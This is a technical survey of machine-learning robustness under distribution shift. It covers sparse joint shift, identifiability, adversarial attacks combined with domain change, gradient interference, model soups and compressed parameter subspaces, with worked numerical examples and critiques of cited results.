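In 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed sparse joint shift. An input has d features, and the label and at most m of the features may change together in any way. If I is the set of features that change and R is the rest, then

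p(x_R | x_I, y) = q(x_R | x_I, y)

In one example, customers start leaving a company more often in some states and less often in others, but those who leave in a given state have the same characteristics as before. Setting m = 0 gives label shift, and setting m = d allows any change.

The definitions disagree about ordinary cases:

| Case | Datta and Shadbolt | Jeon and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
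|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph turned on its side, then repainted in another style | No: adding a turned picture to a repainted one gives a double exposure | Yes, if orientation and style are recorded attributes with different problems | Only if ε is large | No: nearly every pixel changes |
| More ill patients and a slightly different scanner | No: the weights do not set class proportions | Yes, if the training data had few ill patients and none from this scanner | Yes | Only if the scanner affects few features |
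| Disease rates that rise more among the old than the young | No | No: only one attribute has a problem | Only if ε covers the changed mix of ages within each class | Yes |

### Several shifts in one input, or one at a time

Datta and Shadbolt's main results cover many shifts, but each test image has only one kind of perturbation. An average over such tests describes how a network performs when it receives rotated images on one occasion and stylized images on another. It also gives a fixed network's accuracy on a mixed test set. For example, a network that classifies 60% of rotated images and 50% of stylized ones correctly gets 55% on an even mix. The average provides very little information about performance on images that are both rotated and stylized. One experiment in their appendix comes closer to testing joint shift, because it perturbs images from tasks that the networks had not trained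 on.

Even the mixed test set may be harder than the separate tests for a method that selects parameters. If the method chooses one parameter set for a whole batch, that set has to suit both halves.

Changed class proportions are a special case, since they cannot be detected from a single input. Their effect on overall accuracy depends on the accuracy on each class, which a change in appearance can alter. Suppose that a network classifies 90% of ill and 90% of healthy patients correctly, and that a new scanner lowers its accuracy on ill patients to 60%. If one patient in ten is ill, the new scanner lowers overall accuracy by three percentage points. If the share of ill patients rises to half under the old scanner, overall accuracy stays at 90%. If both changes occur, it falls to 75%, a loss of 15 points, although the separate losses add up to three.

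### An attack combined with a change of domain

The combined loss can also be almost equal to the sum of the separate losses, or smaller. In *Learn2Weight*, which also proposes a defence, Datta (2022) attacked a network trained to classify Amazon book reviews as positive or negative. Each product category had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. The attacker had no access to the network or its training data, so trained a substitute on another category. The attacker then picked reviews that the substitute classified correctly and changed some of their words to raise the substitute's loss. For instance, "Purchased this toy" became "obtained this toys". The book network then classified the altered reviews.

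| Reviews | Vocabulary shared with books | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy if the two losses added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | 0.880 | 0.525 | – |
| Magazines | 0.455 | 0.745 | 0.395 | 0.390 |
| Baby products | 0.381 | 0.726 | 0.398 | 0.371 |
| DVDs | 0.255 | 0.646 | 0.421 | 0.291 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its running text mistakenly gives 0.398 for magazines and 0.421 for baby products.

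For magazines, the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the loss from the new domain (13.5 points) and the loss from the attack in the original domain (35.5 points). For DVDs, the combined loss is 13 points smaller than the sum. In much larger tests on images, Jeon and colleagues also found that the hardest of several shifts tends to dominate.

The book network scores 9.9 points higher on unaltered magazine reviews than on unaltered DVD reviews. The attack lowers its score by 35.0 points on magazines and 22.5 on DVDs, so it ends up scoring lower on magazines. The likely reason is that an altered review causes the book network to make an error only if that network relies on the same words as the substitute. Magazine reviews share more vocabulary with book reviews than DVD reviews do, so a substitute trained on magazines probably learned more of the cues that the book network uses.

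The network already misclassified many of the DVD reviews, so the attack had fewer correct predictions to overturn there, but this can't fully explain why accuracy ended up lower on magazines than on DVDs. In the training domain, the attack overturns about 40% of the correct predictions. If it overturned the same share in the other domains, accuracy would be 0.444 on magazines and 0.385 on DVDs. Datta explains the attack with an upper bound on the error that grows with the distance between the altered reviews and the training data. Such a bound doesn't explain why the network does worse on magazines, the closer domain.

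The evidence is rough. Accuracy without attack comes from all the test reviews in a category, while the attack used only those that the substitute had classified correctly. The 2.6-point difference between magazines and DVDs is also small relative to its standard error, which would be about 1.6 points even if the test had used all 2,000 reviews in each category. The 13-point departure from additivity is much harder to explain by chance.

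Similarity between categories does not always determine whether the losses add up. By the paper's main measure, magazines were the least similar of the three categories the attacker tried against a network trained on reviews of baby products. Yet with magazines, the sum of the losses predicted an accuracy of 0.407, and the measured accuracy was 0.401.

### Two explanations for the same X-rays

To correct a joint shift, a developer has to know which parts of the distribution changed, and unlabelled data may not contain this information. Suppose each X-ray at a hospital has one binary feature x, which is 1 if the X-ray shows a certain shadow and 0 if not. In the source data, half of the patients are ill, so p(y=1) = 0.5. The shadow appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so p(x=1|y=1) = 0.8 and p(x=1|y=0) = 0.2. It therefore appears in half of all X-rays in the source data, but in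 74% of them after deployment.

Perhaps the disease has spread. If only the class proportions changed, the new share of ill patients q(y=1) satisfies

0.8 · q(y=1) + 0.2 · (1 − q(y=1)) = 0.74

which gives q(y=1) = 0.9. By Bayes' rule, a patient without a shadow is then ill with probability 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, or 0.69, and the best guess is "ill".

Or perhaps other clinics have begun to refer patients because an earlier scan showed the shadow. Then only the distribution of inputs has changed, and p(y|x) is the same as before. A patient without a shadow is still ill with probability 0.2, so the best guess is "healthy".

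| | The disease has spread (label shift) | Referrals have changed (covariate shift) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 74% | 74% |
| Patients who are ill | 90% | 64.4% |
| Probability of illness with a shadow | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Probability of illness without a shadow | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy of answering "ill" only if there is a shadow | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always answering "ill" | 90% | 64.4% |

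The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. A million more unlabelled X-rays would only make the estimate of 74% more precise. Statisticians call the target distribution "not identifiable", meaning that even an unlimited amount of the available data would not determine it.

Chen and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the inputs do not change at all, as after a change of diagnostic rule.

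### What follows for choosing parameters without labels

Suppose that the hospital has two parameter sets, one of which answers "ill" only if there is a shadow, while the other always answers "ill". A selection method can examine the new X-rays, the source data, and anything that the two networks compute from them, such as their confidence or internal activations. All of this has the same distribution whether the disease has spread or the referrals have changed. The method therefore picks the always-"ill" set with the same probability r in both cases. Its expected accuracy is

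0.80 + 0.10 r if the disease has spread

0.80 − 0.156 r if referrals have changed

The best r is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so no method without target labels can be best in both. The same holds for methods that mix or generate parameters, because their output also depends only on the inputs and the source data. Oracle selection avoids the problem only because it uses the target labels.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for classifiers that may return a set of several labels. For every class, the set has to include the correct label at a fixed rate, such as 90%. They construct two target distributions with identical inputs. In the first, some class also occurs in a region where the classifier's scores make it look unlikely, while in the second it never occurs there.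 A rule without target labels has to include the class in that region to reach the required rate under the first distribution, which makes its sets needlessly large under the second. Randomizing the rule does not avoid this problem.

A few labels can distinguish between explanations that no amount of unlabelled data can separate. In the X-ray example, suppose that a doctor diagnoses ten patients without a shadow. The hospital concludes that the disease has spread if at least five of them are ill, and that the referrals have changed otherwise. This rule gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time if the disease has spread, and about 3% of the time if the referrals have changed. Ten labels are enough only because there are just two candidate explanations. Han and colleagues show that, for K classes, the number of target labels needed to set a separate threshold for each class to within a tolerance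 t grows as K log K / t².

If labels are unavailable, a developer can prepare for the worst case. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) defines a joint shift as a set of limited changes to several causal mechanisms. In its example, a model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test's result. The developer specifies how far the ages and the doctors' testing habits might change, and the method uses only source data to search for the combination of changes that lowers the model's performance most. Without these limits, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick one. In the X-ray example, a developer who considers both explanations possible would keep the network that answers "ill" only if there is a shadow, because it scores 80% under either explanation.

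### Assumptions that make the shift identifiable

If the hospital knows that only the class proportions or only the inputs changed, there is no ambiguity. Under slightly weaker assumptions, the ambiguity can return. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* examines label shift followed by covariate shift, which multiplies p(x, y) by one function of x and one function of y. With the 74% fixed, this still allows any probability of illness between 0 and 1 for a patient without a shadow. Extra constraints can help, such as requiring the function of y to equal the actual change in class proportions, which in this example reduces the shift to pure label shift.

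Relaxed label shift is not enough here either, unless ε is very small. Suppose the shadow's frequency may have changed by up to five percentage points among the ill, and by up to five among the healthy. The share of ill patients could then be anything from 82% to 98%, and the probability of illness without a shadow anything from 0.47 to 0.95, so the best guess for a patient without a shadow could be either "ill" or "healthy". With a limit of four points, the best guess would still be "ill".

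Assuming sparse joint shift can restore identifiability if the inputs have enough features. In the hospital example, the shadow and the disease may then change together in any way, but the frequency of fever among ill and healthy patients stays the same. If the hospital also records fever, and it occurs in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy whether or not they have a shadow, then the probability that a patient without a shadow is ill is (s − 0.1) / 0.8, where s is the share of patients without a shadow who have fever. This share is 65% if the disease has spread and 26% if the referrals have changed, so the hospital can tell the two apart without any diagnoses.

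This calculation relies on knowing that the shadow changed and fever did not. The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers the case where nobody knows which features changed. Let I be the set of features that changed, and let J be any other set of at most m features that might have changed instead. When the values of all the features in I and J are fixed, the remaining features have one source density for each class, weighted by how common the class is. The theorem requires these densities to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The features outside both sets must therefore distinguish the classes.

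The condition cannot hold if I and J together include every feature. Chen and colleagues point out that this can happen when m exceeds d/2. It can also happen when m is exactly d/2, because I and J can then be two halves with no overlap. The shift therefore has to be confined to fewer than half of the features. With the shadow as the only feature, the theorem covers only pure label shift. Adding fever is not enough to cover a change in one unknown feature, which requires at least three features.

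Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, gives a more intuitive reading for two classes, in which the features under suspicion must not already contain all the information about the label. He also describes a partial check that needs no target labels. In the source data, 26% of patients without a shadow have a fever. If this share is the same in the target data, and the corresponding share among patients with a shadow is also unchanged, then under mild conditions sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. A hospital that is confident in one of them can then keep its old probabilities. However, the check cannot detect when both fail.

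Chen and colleagues' method reweights the source data, using only the label and a few features, until the source inputs match the target inputs. They tested it on data about COVID-19 tests. In the source, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target, the researchers raised these rates to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people, as a new variant might. The prediction model's accuracy fell by 15.5 points. Without target labels, their method estimated a fall of 16.7 points and correctly identified age as the feature that had changed. A method that assumes label shift estimated a fall of 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.58.

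The researchers constructed this shift to satisfy the assumption. On three datasets with real changes between states or years, the advantage was smaller. When predicting employment, for example, the typical error of the estimated change was 2.9 or 3.0 points, depending on the version of the method, compared with 5.2 for both older methods. All these datasets are tables with named columns. In an image, a new scanner changes almost every pixel, so the shift is not sparse. Tasche extends the definition to functions of the features, so overall brightness could count as one changed feature, but someone would have to know which function to use.

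Data from several labelled source domains can also help, because they show how the distribution tends to change. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that the target distribution is identifiable if the changes between domains depend on only a few underlying quantities and sufficiently affect the inputs.

Even when a joint shift is identifiable, the estimate of it can be poor. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) separates three requirements: the assumed family of shifts must contain the true shift, the true shift must be identifiable from the target inputs, and the sample must be large enough to estimate it. Choi calls identification weak when very different joint shifts produce input distributions that are hard to tell apart at the available sample size.

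Choi used an estimated shift to adjust a model's predictions and measured the resulting sets of plausible answers. When the assumptions were correct and the inputs informative, the adjustment made these sets about 30% smaller, and they still contained the true answer about as often as intended. When the inputs contained little information about the shift, the sets could miss the true answer far too often. On real data, the adjustment brought no consistent benefit. Deciding when to apply it, using only source labels and target inputs, is still an open problem.

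## One parameter set for all shifts or one for each

A developer who expects several shifts can train one network as a compromise or prepare a different parameter set for each shift. Suppose that shift s occurs with frequency π_s, and that R_s(θ) is the average loss of parameter set θ on data with that shift. The lowest loss that a single parameter set can reach is

L_one = min over θ of Σ_s π_s R_s(θ)

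If the parameters may depend on the shift, the lowest loss is

L_many = Σ_s π_s min over θ of R_s(θ)

L_many is never higher than L_one, because a developer who can choose a parameter set for each shift can still use the same set every time. The difference between the two is the most that test-time parameter selection could gain. A real selection method gains less, because it has to guess the shift from the data. Suppose two shifts are equally common, and each has a specialist network that classifies 90% of images correctly under its own shift and 50% under the other. A compromise network gets 80% under both. A method that picks the right specialist with probability r has accuracy 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), so it beats the compromise only if r is above 75%.

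### Gradient interference

The gradient g_s of the loss R_s under shift s points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and each step of gradient descent moves the weights a small distance the other way. A step of size t against g₁ changes the loss under shift 2 by about −t g₁·g₂. If g₁·g₂ is negative, a small step that lowers the loss under shift 1 raises it under shift 2. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which is the same condition.

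A single parameter set that compromises between two shifts can be less accurate under both than separate sets would be. Suppose a network has one weight θ, and its losses under the two shifts are R₁(θ) = (θ − 1)² and R₂(θ) = (θ + 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the gradients are −2 and +2 and cancel out. Training stops there with a loss of 1 under each shift, although separate weights of 1 and −1 would bring both losses to 0. In larger networks, too, the gradients for two equally common shifts sum to zero at the minimum of the average loss. Either both gradients are zero, or they point in opposite directions and any small step that reduces the loss under one shift increases it under the other.

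Conflict between gradients is less serious before training reaches the minimum. Yu and colleagues point out that the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. They expect problems when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, so its own task improves less than the gradients would suggest and the other task is harmed more.

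Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and likewise for g₂. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the plain sum is (0, 1). This is at right angles to g₁, so a small step along it does nothing for the first task. The corrected gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a step against their sum lowers both losses. But when the gradients are exactly opposite, the corrected ones are both zero, so the method cannot remove the conflict at the compromise itself. Even during training its effect may be small. *Recon* (2023) measured the angles between task gradients and found that such corrections made conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more common in others.

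### What the compromise costs

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* comes close to measuring the difference between the two options. The researchers trained one specialist CIFAR-10 network for each of five ℓ∞ budgets, from 0 (clean images) to 8/255, and another on all five. They also built a conditional network, which takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. The table gives accuracy in percent. The mean for the specialists assumes that someone always picks the network trained for the budget in use.

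| | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for the tested budget | 95.09 | 86.80 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 | 73.96 |
| One network trained on all budgets | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |
| Conditional network, given the true budget | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |
| Conditional network, always set to 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |

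The ordinary compromise loses 2.7 points on average, mostly at the two ends of the range. The last row also uses a single parameter set, because a constant budget makes the rescaling constant. It comes within a point of the specialists, so much of the ordinary compromise's loss seems to come from how that network was trained. The remaining gap is mainly a loss of more than six points on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the conditional network with the same architecture did worse than the matching specialist at every budget, even when it received the true budget.

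Specialist networks need a method for choosing among them. An ensemble of five networks averaged 65.14% on CIFAR-10, while the single specialist for the 8/255 budget averaged 69.79% over all budgets.

A single parameter set can lose more accuracy when it is trained against different types of attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks correctly classified 51.44% of images under those attacks and 14.87% under StAdv, an attack that slightly warps the image. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised accuracy under StAdv to 53.68% but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks to 44.96%. Training on the average of both losses lowered ℓ∞ accuracy further, to 30.05%.

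### Why anyone can average weights

Storing a specialized network for every shift takes a lot of memory, and none of them might suit a shift that falls between two others. Weighted averages of a few networks would give a continuous range of candidates while requiring storage for only those few. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so it is surprising that averaging works.

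Averaging the weights of two networks often doesn't produce one that works well, even when both compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order computes the same function, but each of its weights is the negative of the corresponding weight in the first. The averaged weights are therefore all zero, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes this freedom to reorder neurons as a major obstacle to averaging networks that started from different random weights.

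Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts and measured the test error on the straight line between them. On CIFAR-10, the error of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, rose to 90% at the midpoint, which is no better than guessing. For two more modern architectures, the peaks were 80% and 66%. The researchers then fixed the endpoints w₁ and w₂ and trained a curve with one adjustable bend θ:

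φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂, for t from 0 to 1

At each step they drew a random t and adjusted θ to lower the loss of the network at φ(t). Loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished curve, but the networks on it made usefully different predictions. The existence of such low-loss paths is called mode connectivity.

The average of two networks' parameters lies on the straight line between them, so a curved path of low error is not enough to make averaging work. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when the straight line also has low error. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they made the copies at the very start of training, the error along the line rose to the level of guessing in all but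 the smallest network. The rise almost disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Pretraining gives networks a longer shared training history before fine-tuning, which is further, usually shorter, training for a new purpose. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in the same basin, a region of low loss, while networks trained from random starts do not. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same start can settle in a few different basins, and that sharing a basin can indicate that models generalise in the same way under domain shift.

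In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found that multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not only lines, connect many independently trained networks. In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) trained such a region in one run. At each step they drew a random weighted average of several endpoint networks, computed its loss, and updated all the endpoints. They also pushed the endpoints towards right angles to one another so that the region would contain networks with different predictions, whereas Datta and Shadbolt's distance penalty is meant to keep networks close together.

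The usual explanation for averaging within a basin is that the loss there is roughly bowl-shaped, or convex. For a convex loss and weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1,

R_s(Σᵢ wᵢ θᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ R_s(θᵢ)

If the loss were convex in the parameters, the averaged network's loss under any shift would be no higher than the weighted average of the losses of the networks it combines. But that convexity itself needs explaining, and *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) still calls it unclear why linear averaging works so well.

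### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "model soup" in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. A uniform soup averages the parameters of all the networks. To build a greedy soup, they added networks to the average one at a time, from most to least accurate on held-out ImageNet images, and kept each one only if the average's accuracy on those images did not fall.

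| | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean over five natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single network | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Average of all 72 networks (uniform soup) | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Average of selected networks (greedy soup) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble that averages outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |

Both soups gained about three points or more under the shifts without using any data from those shifts. A soup also takes no more compute to run than one network. The gain was much smaller for a larger pretrained network, from 84.68% to 85.02%.

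Source accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under the shifts. The two best single networks differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under the shifts. The greedy soup, whose ingredients are selected by ImageNet accuracy, is slightly less accurate under the shifts than the uniform soup.

### Soups of networks with different kinds of robustness

These soups all combine networks trained for the same purpose. Croce and colleagues instead combined networks trained against different attacks, so the weight given to each network also determines which attacks the soup resists.

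They began on CIFAR-10 with a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, then fine-tuned copies of it for ten epochs (passes through the training data) against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. Starting from a robust network matters, because such short fine-tuning does not work well from an ordinary one. Let θ∞ be the original parameter set and θ∞→1 the set fine-tuned against ℓ1 attacks. The soups of these two are

w θ∞ + (1 − w) θ∞→1

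Lowering w from 1 to 0 gradually reduced ℓ∞ robustness and increased ℓ1 robustness. For more similar pairs of norms, some soups with intermediate values of w resisted an attack better than the network trained against it. The same method worked on ImageNet, where even a third of an epoch of fine-tuning produced usable ingredients.

Next they combined three CIFAR-10 networks, one for each norm, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The best soup, which gave no weight to the ℓ2 network, withstood all three attacks on 42.0% of images. Joint training, in which the network learns from the strongest of the three attacks on each image, reached 47.2%. With only two norms, joint training also beat the soups for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the most dissimilar pair, but did about as well as the soups for the other pairs. But soups let the developer change the balance between norms later without retraining, whereas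 joint training fixes it in advance.

The weights can be negative. On ImageNet, the soup of θ∞ and θ∞→2 with the best ℓ∞ robustness gave θ∞ a weight w above 1, and so gave θ∞→2 a negative weight. Croce and colleagues therefore included negative weights when they studied natural shifts.

In that experiment, the ingredients were four vision transformers (a type of image network): one robust to ℓ∞ attacks and three fine-tuned from it, for ℓ2 attacks, ℓ1 attacks and clean images. The four weights had to sum to 1, and each ranged from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. By the researchers' count, this gave 460 soups. They tested every soup on 1,000 labelled images from ImageNet and 1,000 from each of seven variants. They then chose the best soup for each dataset and the single soup with the best average over all eight.

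This is test-time parameter selection with a small labelled sample. To find out how small the sample could be, they repeated the selection 50 times with each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500 images, and scored the chosen soups on 500 other images. With about 100 or more images, accuracy was high and varied little between samples.

### What a separate soup for each dataset gains

The single soup and the dataset-specific soups use the same ingredients and the same labelled images, so the difference in their performance measures the value of choosing parameters separately for each dataset.

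| Dataset | Single soup (%) | Soup for each dataset (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.49 | 82.29 | −0.20 |
| ImageNet-ReaL (corrected labels) | 87.85 | 87.89 | +0.04 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 71.99 | 71.95 | −0.04 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 34.31 | 38.27 | +3.96 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 53.84 | 56.39 | +2.55 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.84 | 40.73 | +0.89 |
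| Conflict stimuli (the shape of one object with the texture of another) | 38.52 | 67.03 | +28.51 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions) | 66.82 | 69.34 | +2.52 |
| Mean of all eight | 59.46 | 64.24 | +4.78 |
| Mean without conflict stimuli | 62.45 | 63.84 | +1.39 |

About three quarters of the average gain comes from the conflict stimuli. That dataset has only 1,280 images, and Croce and colleagues used all of them both to select the soup and to test it, so the score of 67.03% is somewhat too high. But this bias cannot explain most of the gain. The standard error of an accuracy near 67% on 1,280 images is about 1.3 points, so even if all 460 soups were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be only about four points too high.

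On the conflict stimuli, where the gain was large, the best soups all gave the network fine-tuned on clean images a weight of −0.4, the lowest value allowed. On ImageNet and the variants closest to it, the same network had a weight of 0.8 or 1. Croce and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes networks rely on texture and that the negative weight reduces this tendency, which would explain the gain. No single soup can give the same network both weights, so these shifts need different parameter sets.

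Much of the benefit doesn't require mixing, though. The ℓ∞-robust network alone gets 59.45% on the conflict stimuli, so switching to it would recover 21 of the 28.5 points. Picking the better of this network and the single soup for each dataset would give a mean of 62.35%, 60% of the way from the single soup to the dataset-specific soups. This is oracle selection, since it uses the test scores, but it shows that a very short list of candidates may be enough when the shifts differ greatly.

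On the seven other datasets, separate soups gain only 1.4 points on average, and nothing on the three closest to the source distribution. The figure for ImageNet-C may understate the possible gain, because the researchers chose one soup for all 15 types of corruption in that dataset, each at five levels of severity. For two of these types, the best soups moved towards the ℓ1-robust network as pixelation grew worse, and towards the ℓ∞-robust network as JPEG compression grew worse.

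The single soup is also not clearly better than existing methods. It averages 59.46%, compared with 60.14% for AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked images together, and 60.02% for an ensemble of the four ingredients, which takes four times as much computation. The dataset-specific soups beat both, but unlike the baselines, they used labelled images from each shift. Croce and colleagues left setting the weights without labels to later work.

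### Weight averaging since 2025

Several recent methods reduce the computation needed to make a soup or search for a better one. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, start from one fine-tuned network instead of dozens. They split the change that fine-tuning made to each layer into strong and weak directions and give the two parts different weights. On CLIP networks under natural shifts, this kept much of the benefit of a soup. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) uses validation data to guide a short search around averages of several networks.

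*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) averages the outputs of several adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a large network. It then stacks their weight matrices into one larger adapter that computes exactly the same average. Averaging outputs removes the main restriction on ordinary soups, which is that the models must share a loss basin.

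These methods mostly try to improve the compromise. Research on merging networks fine-tuned for different tasks has more to say about the choice between one parameter set and many, because it connects soups to gradient interference. Suppose that each network takes a single gradient step of size η from a common start θ₀, so that θᵢ = θ₀ − η gᵢ. A soup whose weights sum to 1 is then

Σᵢ wᵢ θᵢ = θ₀ − η Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ

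Joint training would take this same step if it gave loss i the weight wᵢ. Crisostomi shows that with longer fine-tuning, the two differ by a term of order η². To this approximation, averaging networks still leaves interference between their gradients, but it lets the developer choose the weights wᵢ after training, when some data from the new distribution may be available.

One of Crisostomi's methods reduces the interference by making the main directions of the different networks' weight changes more nearly perpendicular before combining them. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points on benchmarks with 20 tasks. He also argues that a fixed merged network is less accurate than it could be because it treats every input alike. His alternative compares a network's internal response to each input with the directions associated with each task, then merges only the relevant directions. It needs no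 additional training data and achieved the best results on eight of nine benchmarks. However, those benchmarks consist of separate tasks, which may be easier to identify from an input than two shifts of the same task.

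## Compressed parameter subspaces: the method and its results

A soup of separately trained networks works only if the networks happen to lie in the same basin. Datta and Shadbolt instead train the networks together and penalise the distance between their parameters, so that networks trained on different shifts should end up close enough to mix. Test-time parameter selection then depends on whether the resulting subspace contains good parameter sets for new shifts and whether they can be found without test labels.

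### How the training works

The algorithm trains N networks side by side, usually three.

1. Draw one random parameter set and copy it N times, so that all the networks start from the same point.
2. Give each network i its own training data Dᵢ. On CIFAR-10, these are parts of the training images, each altered in its own way (with its own backdoor trigger, painting style or angle of rotation). On CIFAR-100, each network has its own task.
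3. In each epoch, take the networks in turn and go through the batches of each network's data.
4. For each batch (x, y), compute the loss Lᵢ given below.
5. Move θᵢ one step down the gradient of Lᵢ.
6. After the last epoch, return all N parameter sets.

The loss is the ordinary one plus β times the average cosine distance to the other networks:

Lᵢ = ℓ(f(θᵢ; x), y) + β · (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} [1 − θᵢ·θⱼ / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θⱼ‖)]

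The cosine distance between two weight vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths, so two networks are at distance 0 if one's weights are all twice the other's. The main experiments use β = 1.

The N trained parameter sets θᵢ are the end-points of the subspace, which consists of all sums Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ with each αᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights αᵢ do not have to add up to 1.

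In training runs of 5,000 epochs, the penalty clearly reduced the distance between networks trained on differently perturbed images. Between networks trained on backdoored images, the plotted cosine distance reaches about 0.05 without the penalty (an angle of about 18 degrees) and about 0.001 with it (less than 3 degrees). Between networks trained on different tasks, the distance reaches about 0.1 with or without the penalty. Datta and Shadbolt suggest that networks for some tasks may need to stay a minimum distance apart because the tasks have few features in common.

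However, these plots don't show how compressed the tested subspaces were. To save computation, the researchers stopped training all the other networks as soon as the training loss fell to 1.0. In the long runs, the distance rose substantially before it fell, so some of the tested networks may have stopped training before the compression took place.

### Four ways to use the subspace

| Method | Parameters used | Uses test labels |
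|---|---|---|
| Centre | The plain average of the end-points | No |
| Ensemble | 1,000 random points in the subspace, whose predictions are averaged | No |
| Best interpolated point | The weighted sum with the lowest loss on the test data | Yes |
| Best end-point | The end-point with the lowest loss on the test data | Yes |

The centre takes no more storage or computation than one ordinary network. The ensemble only needs to store the N end-points, but runs 1,000 networks on each input.

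The last two methods use oracle selection, which chooses and scores the winner on the same labelled test data. According to the appendix, the search for the best interpolated point tries 50 values for each weight, or 50³ = 125,000 candidates for three networks. Part of the winner's lead is therefore due to luck, as with Croce and colleagues' soups for the conflict stimuli.

### What the theorems establish

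Datta and Shadbolt offer three theorems in support of the method:

- Each network's final parameters depend on the other networks' data as well as its own.
- When training converges, the gradients of the different networks' losses point in the same direction.
- The best parameter set for a blend of two datasets is closer, on average, to the points of a compressed subspace than to those of an uncompressed one.

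The proof of the first theorem treats the network as a product θX and its loss as θX − Y, adds the squared Euclidean distance to the other networks, and solves for the θ at which the total is zero. But training minimizes a loss rather than solving for its zero, and θX − Y has no minimum because it can be arbitrarily negative. The proof also replaces Σθₙ² with (Σθₙ)²/N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the former is at least as large as the latter, and they are equal only if all the other networks are identical. The algorithm uses neither this loss nor this distance.

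A small example with a proper loss shows which conclusions hold. Take the one-weight networks from the previous section, with losses (θ₁ − 1)² and (θ₂ + 1)², and add β(θ₁ − θ₂)² to each. Setting each network's gradient to zero gives

θ₁ = (1 + βθ₂)/(1 + β) and θ₂ = (−1 + βθ₁)/(1 + β)

so each parameter does depend on the other network, as the first theorem says. The solution is θ₁ = 1/(1 + 2β) and θ₂ = −1/(1 + 2β). With β = 1, the networks settle at 1/3 and −1/3 instead of 1 and −1.

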